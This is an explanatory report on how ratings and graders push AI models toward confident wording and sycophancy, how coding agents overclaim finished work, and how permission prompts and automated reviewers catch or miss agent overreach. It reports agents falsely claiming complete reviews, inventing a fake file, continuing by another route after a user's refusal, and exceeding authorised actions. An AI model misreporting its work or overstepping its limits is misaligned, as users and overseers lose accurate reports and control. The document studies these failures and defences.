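| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

When β is 1, the model matches the raters' preferences exactly, and when β is higher, it exaggerates them. This can happen even if no rater feels strongly about confidence, as long as raters lean in the same direction on average.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose four drafts differ only in wording, and each is equally likely to be confident or hedged. If the reward model consistently scores confident wording even slightly higher, the highest-scoring draft will be confident 94% of the time. This would be true even if raters had chosen the confident version only 51% of the time.

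A slight preference for confident answers need not make a model less accurate. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, which gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.1 in log-odds. A hedged correct answer would still have an advantage of about 0.9 over a confident wrong one. Training therefore still favors correct answers where raters can recognize them, but it also favors confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. The resulting model may make fewer mistakes, but its confident wording will make them harder for readers to spot.

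Shapira and colleagues mainly studied agreement with users' false beliefs, but their central result applies to any behavior. Roughly, training makes a behavior more common if the original model's responses with that behavior tend to score higher than its responses without it. The effect is largest when the original model shows the behavior only some of the time, and almost disappears when it nearly always or nearly never does. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this shifted behavior in every setup they tried.

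### Reward models and hedged answers

Reward models penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

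This may come more from a dislike of hedging than a love of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that an earlier reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human choices they examined, raters showed no preference for emphatic language but tended to reject hedged responses. Some of the hedged responses may have been worse answers, since a writer who hedges may also know less. Fein and colleagues ruled out that explanation by keeping the answer the same.

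If raters mainly dislike hedges, training should produce a model that states everything flatly rather than one that keeps insisting it is certain. Readers may find flat statements harder to guard against, because these don't draw attention to how sure the model sounds.

Fein and colleagues also found a fairly easy correction. They averaged the differences in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers to find a pattern associated with hedging. They then removed that pattern before the model calculated its score. The corrected reward models preferred direct answers on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers where they couldn't. The researchers judged sycophancy too complex for this kind of fix. To address it, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to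 keep training from making the model more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how ratings can mislead a company in both training and testing. The reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

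OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. The main warning came from a few expert testers, who said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions in the A/B test and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test wasn't an independent check on this update, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include the same kind of clicks it had used in training.

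The release finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception and false answers to track progress, but it promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good.

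Some users were also strongly attached to the more balanced GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. When the company withdrew that model in August 2025, they objected so strongly that it brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 X posts from the week of the withdrawal. Over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% called it a companion.

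OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A petition to keep it gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and some users started building their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though many others couldn't choose it because they didn't pay for a subscription. Those who wanted it back had told the company they liked its warmth and conversational style, which isn't the same as wanting flattery. Their protests are therefore poor evidence of what most customers want, but OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

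### When hedges help

A model that isn't sure can also answer and express its doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for this because a model that refuses whenever it is unsure withholds too many good answers. In their simulation, a model got 25% of its answers wrong. Refusing enough questions to reduce that to 5% also meant withholding 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence only roughly matched which answers were right.

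The effect of a hedge depends partly on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard trivia questions along with the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is less of a warning. A vendor that measures how much hedging reduces reliance in English can't assume the effect will be the same in other languages.

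Putting the hedges in the right places matters even more. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses and places it. The person can't see the AI's pieces or board, so a description like "the pink piece" may lead to the wrong choice. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges, varying the AI's messages, and asked whether they would accept each move.

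| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus hedges on some wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Saying exactly which piece the AI had placed, without any hedging, produced about half of the improvement in the third row. Adding hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points, though this difference was only just statistically significant. People still accepted most correct moves.

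But the researchers had used the right answers to decide where to put those hedges, which a vendor can't do in a real product. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedges were on wrong moves. Since about 64% of all the moves were wrong, this was little better than placing hedges at random. On the correct moves that got a hedge by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Customers may therefore be right to dislike hedges this poorly targeted, and a vendor might do better to start with more specific descriptions.

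### From answers to reports on finished work

These studies asked people to judge answers, advice or single moves in a puzzle, so they don't show whether people also dislike hedges in an agent's report on a long task. There are reasons to expect the dislike to be either stronger or weaker there.

Someone who asks an agent to fix a program needs the program to work and may soon find out if it doesn't, which could make them value candor more than someone asking a trivia question. But candor can also create work. If an agent reports that it couldn't confirm that refunds still go through, somebody has to check, so the customer may prefer a report that simply says the job is done.

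The puzzle experiment comes closest to delegated work, because the AI acts and then describes what it did. But the participants were watching recordings and had nothing at stake. The researchers also measured which moves people accepted rather than which messages they liked, so better hedges could reduce mistakes and still get lower ratings.

A vendor could test this by giving customers identical finished work with one of two reports: a plain statement of success, or one that also names what the agent didn't check. Some of the work should contain flaws the vendor already knows about. Customers would rate the report immediately, then rate the agent as a whole a few weeks later, after they'd had time to run into the flaws. If customers given the plain report gave higher ratings at first but lower ones later, the vendor would know not to train on the immediate ratings.

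## Checking an agent's report that the work is done

The longer a task runs, the more the customer depends on the agent's final report. A customer who watches an agent fix one test can remember what it did, but after an overnight job they may find hundreds of tool calls and a few paragraphs of summary, and will usually read just the summary. Later agents rely on the report too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that when a project takes several sessions, each new agent starts from the records the last one left. A false claim that nobody catches can become an assumption in later work.

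In early tests, researchers gave agents tasks they couldn't honestly complete and recorded what the agents reported. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled the tools that 11 models needed to read a file. The agents failed to mention the problem in 27.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. In other tasks, some agents that couldn't download a file wrote a fake one and carried on. Those models are now old, and few customers assign impossible tasks, so it is more useful to know what agents report when they could have done the work.

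### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five file-review tasks: planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to release. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the last three, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files were small enough for every model to hold in memory at once. The instructions did not pressure the agent to cheat, and they asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

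A program then searched the results of the agent's tool calls for lines that appeared in only one file. If the agent had seen even one such line, the file counted as read. Another model compared the agent's report with the list of unread files and decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, admitted that it left files unread, or not mentioned them.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read every file or didn't disclose that it hadn't. A customer would therefore have been misled in about 55% of all runs.

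| Model | Read from every file | False claim, if incomplete | Gap left out, if incomplete | Gap admitted, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Someone who asks for a full review and gets a list of problems will probably assume that the agent looked at everything, so the list can mislead even if it contains no false statements. Grok 4.6 would therefore look honest on a test that counted only false statements. Fable 5 read from every file more often than any other model, but when it didn't, it usually claimed that it had. The share of all runs that were misleading may be the most useful figure for buyers, who should care about both habits. It was 36% for Opus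 5, 40% for Fable 5, 62% for Grok 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

Making agents more thorough didn't make them more candid. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helpers that do part of an agent's work. Requiring them generally increased the share of runs that covered every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that still had gaps were misleading, depending on the model.

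The unread files mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
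| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Runs with a false claim of completeness missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of complete runs. These groups contain different mixes of tasks and models, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files. For example, admissions were especially common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find.

The last row shows how a company could penalize candor. If it ranked agents only by how many defects they found, the runs with honest admissions would come last. Yet those runs misled the customer least, because the customer knew that someone still had to check the rest.

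File coverage is a crude measure of a review. An agent that reads one line of every file gets full credit, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file covered less than half of the lines. The measure can also be too strict, since a skilled reviewer may skip a file that obviously doesn't matter, and OverclaimBench classifies the report as misleading if it doesn't mention the skipped file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce misleading reports. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They warn against applying these rates to agent work in general.

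### Reports from real projects

To study ordinary work, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat's open-source coding sessions and compared the claims in each report with what the agent had done up to that point. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was unfaithful, and 57 reports contained three or more unfaithful claims. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went further than the evidence or if the record contradicted it, so their definition is broader than overclaiming.

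They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were unfaithful after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often made real progress. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request was still broken.

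A narrower definition gives a lower rate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents. In 9 of 61 final reports, the agent made a claim of completion that its own records contradicted. The researchers found no such contradiction in reports where the agent admitted partial failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a buyer can trust an admission of partial failure more than a claim of success.

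In their 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 breakdowns in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported the state of their own work in 22.58% of these. Of the 1,504 breakdowns of all kinds with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended only after the developer pushed back, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in about 3%.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different.

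| Result | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | OverclaimBench runs with unread files | A false claim of a complete review, or no mention of the gap |
| 37.24% | Work reports sampled from real sessions | At least one claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support |
| 22.58% | Breakdowns that developers complained about | The agent misreporting the state of its own work |

The last figure, 22.58%, is a share of developers' complaints, not of all sessions or reports. It leaves out false claims that developers missed, and it would fall if other complaints rose, even if agents' reports stayed the same. The two studies of real use also share some data. SWE-chat supplied some of Tang and colleagues' sessions, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues had found.

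Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less common per user message, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew. The larger share doesn't necessarily mean that false reports became more frequent. If, for example, breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 30%, false reports would have fallen slightly, from 2 to 1.8 per 100 messages.

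Part of the rise may also come from a change in how people use agents. False reports made up 26.66% of breakdowns in command-line sessions and 20.36% of those in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period. The share rose within each setting, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data therefore support the modest conclusion that agents improved faster at avoiding other kinds of breakdown than at reporting accurately.

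### Whether customers reward false reports

Customers dislike the false reports they catch. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, 40.28% of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, counting the message in which the user first challenged the claim. The rate was 17.90% in randomly chosen messages from other sessions. After the first challenge, 30.71% of user messages still expressed dissatisfaction, and a typical case took three more user turns to resolve. The comparison messages came from different tasks, so some of the dissatisfaction was probably about broken software rather than the false claim.

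But users had caught the agent in all of these cases. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users describe online, paraphrases a user who later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Until then, the user had no reason to complain and could have given an excellent rating at the end of the session.

A simple example shows how this affects incentives. Suppose customers give five stars to a report of success that they believe, one star to a report that they know is false, and three stars to an honest report of unfinished work. If they discover a false report before rating it with probability d, its average rating is:

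5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d

False reports therefore get higher ratings on average than honest ones whenever customers catch fewer than half of the false ones before rating the work. If customers catch one in five, false reports average 4.2 stars, even though these customers give the lowest possible rating to every false report they catch. A vendor could correct this by making false claims easier to detect or by asking for ratings later.

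People dislike refusals and hedges, which suggests that they may also rate honest reports of unfinished work poorly. None of these studies measured how poorly, and the result depends on the size of that effect.

### How grading could teach an agent to overclaim

Developers also use other models to grade an agent's work in training, and a grader given only the final report can make the same mistake as a customer. Suppose an agent attempts a 40-file review three times. On the first attempt it reads all 40 files and reports 40, on the second it reads 15 but reports 40, and on the third it reads 15 and reports 15. A grader that accepts these reports as true might award 1 point for each of the first two attempts and 0.5 for the third. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the first two behaviors equally and discourage the third. If the agent also has a limited number of tool calls, the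 false report is the easiest way to get full marks.

Evidence supports parts of this explanation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five models as judges of whether agents had succeeded. On one benchmark, the judges relied on confident closing language, and none scored above 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Yang and colleagues also cite a case in which a model trained to simulate software learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate.

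According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. It is impossible to tell how much the training helped without an otherwise identical model trained without it.

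Smyth and colleagues did not test whether grading causes the overclaiming in OverclaimBench, so that link is still an inference. It fits Redwood Research's argument that agents learn to pursue apparent success, but they also offer another explanation. If training tasks are easy enough, an agent always does the work it reports, so finishing the work and saying that it is finished earn the same reward. The agent reports unfinished work as finished only when a customer assigns something long and tedious. Even a perfect grader wouldn't prevent this, because there would be no false reports in training to penalize. The remedy would be to train agents on tasks that tempt them to stop early.

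Customers' role is even less certain. Their ratings could add to the pressure on agents to overclaim, but graders written entirely by developers could produce the same behavior, so overclaiming alone does not show that customers caused it.

### Comparing claims with the action record

A customer can check a report by asking which action would show that each important claim is true. The agent's record usually contains some real work, so confirming that a test ran or a file changed isn't enough. Yang and colleagues' cases show what else to look for.

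| Claim | What had happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "All clean" | The agent kept only a line of output saying that a tool had checked 236 files, which didn't show whether it had found errors | The tool's full output |
| Production was "deployed and healthy" | The successful health check was for an older version | Which version the check covered |
| "All changes are in place" | The agent updated one form, but other controls on the page still worked the old way | Every place the request covered |
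| A plugin "should start normally" | A test with a stand-in for the real program passed, but the plugin hung in actual use | The conditions of the test |

Checking every claim this closely would use up much of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense to start with the claims people rely on when deciding whether to merge, deploy or pay for a change. Some checks need no judgment. For example, a script can test a claim that the agent read every file by comparing the files in the project with those that appear in the agent's tool results, much as OverclaimBench did.

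### Asking what the agent left undone

A direct question can bring out problems that the report omits. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on logs in which an agent had requested a broad set of data that never arrived. Each log ended with a question that only the missing data could answer. The model ignored the problem in 73 of 100 answers and used older, narrower data. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs tested.

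More general requests worked less well. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut the number of answers that ignored the problem from 73 to 9, but in 83 answers the model mentioned the problem and still used the old data. Rocchia also asked the model to end its answer with a structured record that included a section for unresolved items. In 70 of 100 records, the model said nothing was unresolved. The record never revealed a gap that the main answer had omitted, so a customer who relied on it for extra assurance would have gained nothing.

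A status line may work better when it concerns one specific step and comes before the answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tools that returned unusable data. With typical instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented or misrepresented the result in 14.1% of cases. Almost none of this happened when the tool clearly signaled an error. The rate fell to 0.87% when the model had to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering.

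Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and retrieving one value is much simpler than reviewing a project, so these results don't prove that the position of the line made the difference. But it is plausible that a model is less likely to contradict an answer it has already written. Before reading the summary, a customer could ask in a separate message, "Which files didn't you open, which tests didn't you run, and which tool calls failed?" The answers still need spot checks. Rocchia reports results for the direct question only on logs with missing data, so they don't show how often the model would answer yes when nothing was wrong. He also designed the record format he tested, and the model was reading someone else's log, not describing its own work.

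### Using a separate checker

A separate model can do the comparison if it checks the record instead of judging whether the report sounds convincing. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, looks for evidence in the agent's record, and gives a reason for each verdict. Their list of common problems guides what it looks for.

They tested it on 2,356 claims they had already labeled, and compared it with the same model given only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

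| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them, missed 60 and wrongly flagged about 40 others. It caught one agent claiming that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, though the installation command normally creates that file.

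The detector's alarms would be less reliable with a more accurate agent. About one claim in five was unfaithful in this test. If only one in 50 were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, more than half of its alarms would be false. The test also excluded claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the record. Yang and colleagues produced the labels themselves, so the detector may share some of their mistakes. The sessions all came from public projects rather than companies' private systems.

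A buyer without a detailed checker could use a much simpler detector, based on word frequencies, to decide which reports to check. Advani found that such detectors caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best AI judge when both flagged the same number of reports. But they need calibrating for each kind of work, and an agent could probably learn to avoid the words that trigger them.

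Detailed checkers have a similar weakness if a vendor trains an agent on their verdicts. Yang and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to evade the checker instead of reporting more accurately. A vendor that trains this way should therefore have people compare a random sample of reports with the record, including reports that the checker passed.

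## Deciding when an agent should ask permission

A permission prompt lets the user stop an agent before it deletes the wrong database table, whereas checking the agent's report can only reveal the mistake after the table is gone. Yet users approve almost every prompt. They may care more about speed than safety, or they may have learned that prompts aren't worth reading. If users care too little about safety, the vendor may need to set limits they can't switch off, but if the prompts are the problem, the vendor needs a better safeguard.

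### What users do when an agent asks

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because most prompts are for routine commands, and someone who read every one would also approve nearly all of them. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are clearly willing to say no to an agent, although many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety.

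Many users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who always use bypass mode.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, though some of those people may have thought they were making a narrow exception for running scripts.

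People also grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

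Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users' tasks may also take longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt in each turn even if they weren't watching more closely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is useful supervision, but users can't do it fast enough to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

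### How often people notice a dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

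The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's stayed the same.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for example, people who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts by then and would be overrepresented in the late group. Some of the decline could then reflect differences between the groups rather than fatigue.

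Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer would probably be more careful with a command that affected their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive than usual. Real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode on these commands. That seems unlikely for someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day, though not for someone reviewing a single change to a live system.

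A system can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking everything, and Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in this experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. That 17% is only nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

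In most of those misses, the reviewing model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier pull request, but hasn't necessarily agreed to a forced upload that overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

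The evidence from real use is weaker. In Anthropic's sample of flagged sessions, serious harm was more common with manual approval than with auto mode (6.3% versus 2.4%), but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous attempt, and those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's rate.

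The share of sessions that include a block is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevented. Anthropic cites a figure of about 10% at the payroll company Gusto to show that auto mode is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, even if the agent never tries anything dangerous.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted in August 2026 that automated review is better than asking people to approve every few steps. He pointed out that automated review would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

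### Independent tests of automated review

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests about managing software systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left something important vague, such as which resources to change or how far the change should reach. The agents took 253 actions that altered something, and auto mode missed 81% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorized.

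Part of the reason was that auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project, and these made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual cleanup command wasn't available, for example, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had a similar effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorized actions in cleanup tasks. The reviewing model also made errors on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

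These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose requests that were hard to interpret. Anthropic has also improved auto mode since the test in April 2026. The reviewer now gets more information, such as whether a code repository is public. After similar changes, its miss rate on artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

AmPermBench shows that asking the user is most useful when a request is ambiguous. If someone types "delete the old environments", a second model can only guess which ones they meant, but the user knows. If the agent lists the three environments it is about to delete, the user can tell better than any reviewer whether they are the right ones.

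For other commands, even the user may not know what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the command might remove only the build files in one project but also the source code and its history in another. The command looks identical in both, so the user can't tell what it will delete just by reading the prompt carefully.

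The researchers tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first had 682 ordinary requests that could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Harm occurred in 19.7% of these tasks without any approval system and 14.8% with auto mode. The second set had 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these without an approval system and 62.7% with auto mode, but with so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and the reviewer, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent. The results are therefore better evidence about the design of auto mode than about Anthropic's product.

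Wu and colleagues also built an alternative called Caper, which lets the reviewer see a command's effects before deciding:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there, with no network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what connections it attempted.
3. It gives the reviewing model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
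4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10% on the ordinary requests and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden ones. In one task, the user asked for a database update, and the command that ran it also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user wanted.

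Seeing the effects of commands also reduced false alarms. In a simpler setup, a reviewer that saw only the conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked the same as dangerous ones. When it also saw the report of effects, it blocked 1%. But Caper can't take back an email or a payment, and malicious code might detect the test run and behave differently later. The researchers built one of the two benchmarks themselves, and neither benchmark included an attacker trying to fool Caper.

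False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated wrongful blocks may lead users to disable a safeguard or grant broader access. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions but half of its users get annoyed and switch it off, while a lenient one catches 80% and a tenth of its users switch it off. If both groups face the same dangers, the strict reviewer stops 47.5% of dangerous actions overall and the lenient one stops 72%.

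### What people say about prompts

People describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

Respondents' stated limits were much firmer. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant root access, which gives a program complete control of a computer, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Most also said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

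These answers may be sincere. Anthropic's testers were not the people who gave them, and someone may reliably refuse the root requests they notice but click through others without noticing. Users can also grant access without realizing it. An agent in bypass mode can usually read any file the user can, including one containing passwords, even if the user would have refused a prompt asking for it.

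The practitioners complained mostly about the constant clicking. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". They weren't asking for less protection. Over half wanted finer control over what agents can access, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done.

Refusing a prompt can also do less than the user expects. After another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is helpful if the user objected only to one command. If the user objected to the goal, the agent needs to know that, and it can't learn this from a click on "deny".

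A vendor might try to avoid permission prompts by predicting the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a system that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. But the participants considered hypothetical cases one at a time. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a system trained on their clicks could be 97% accurate by approving everything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since users may be tired or facing a deadline.

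### Letting people write the rules in advance

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to let users decide once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 necessary actions and seven that overreached, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

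Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

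| Result | Approve every action | Model approves routine actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant. Some of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the original participants.

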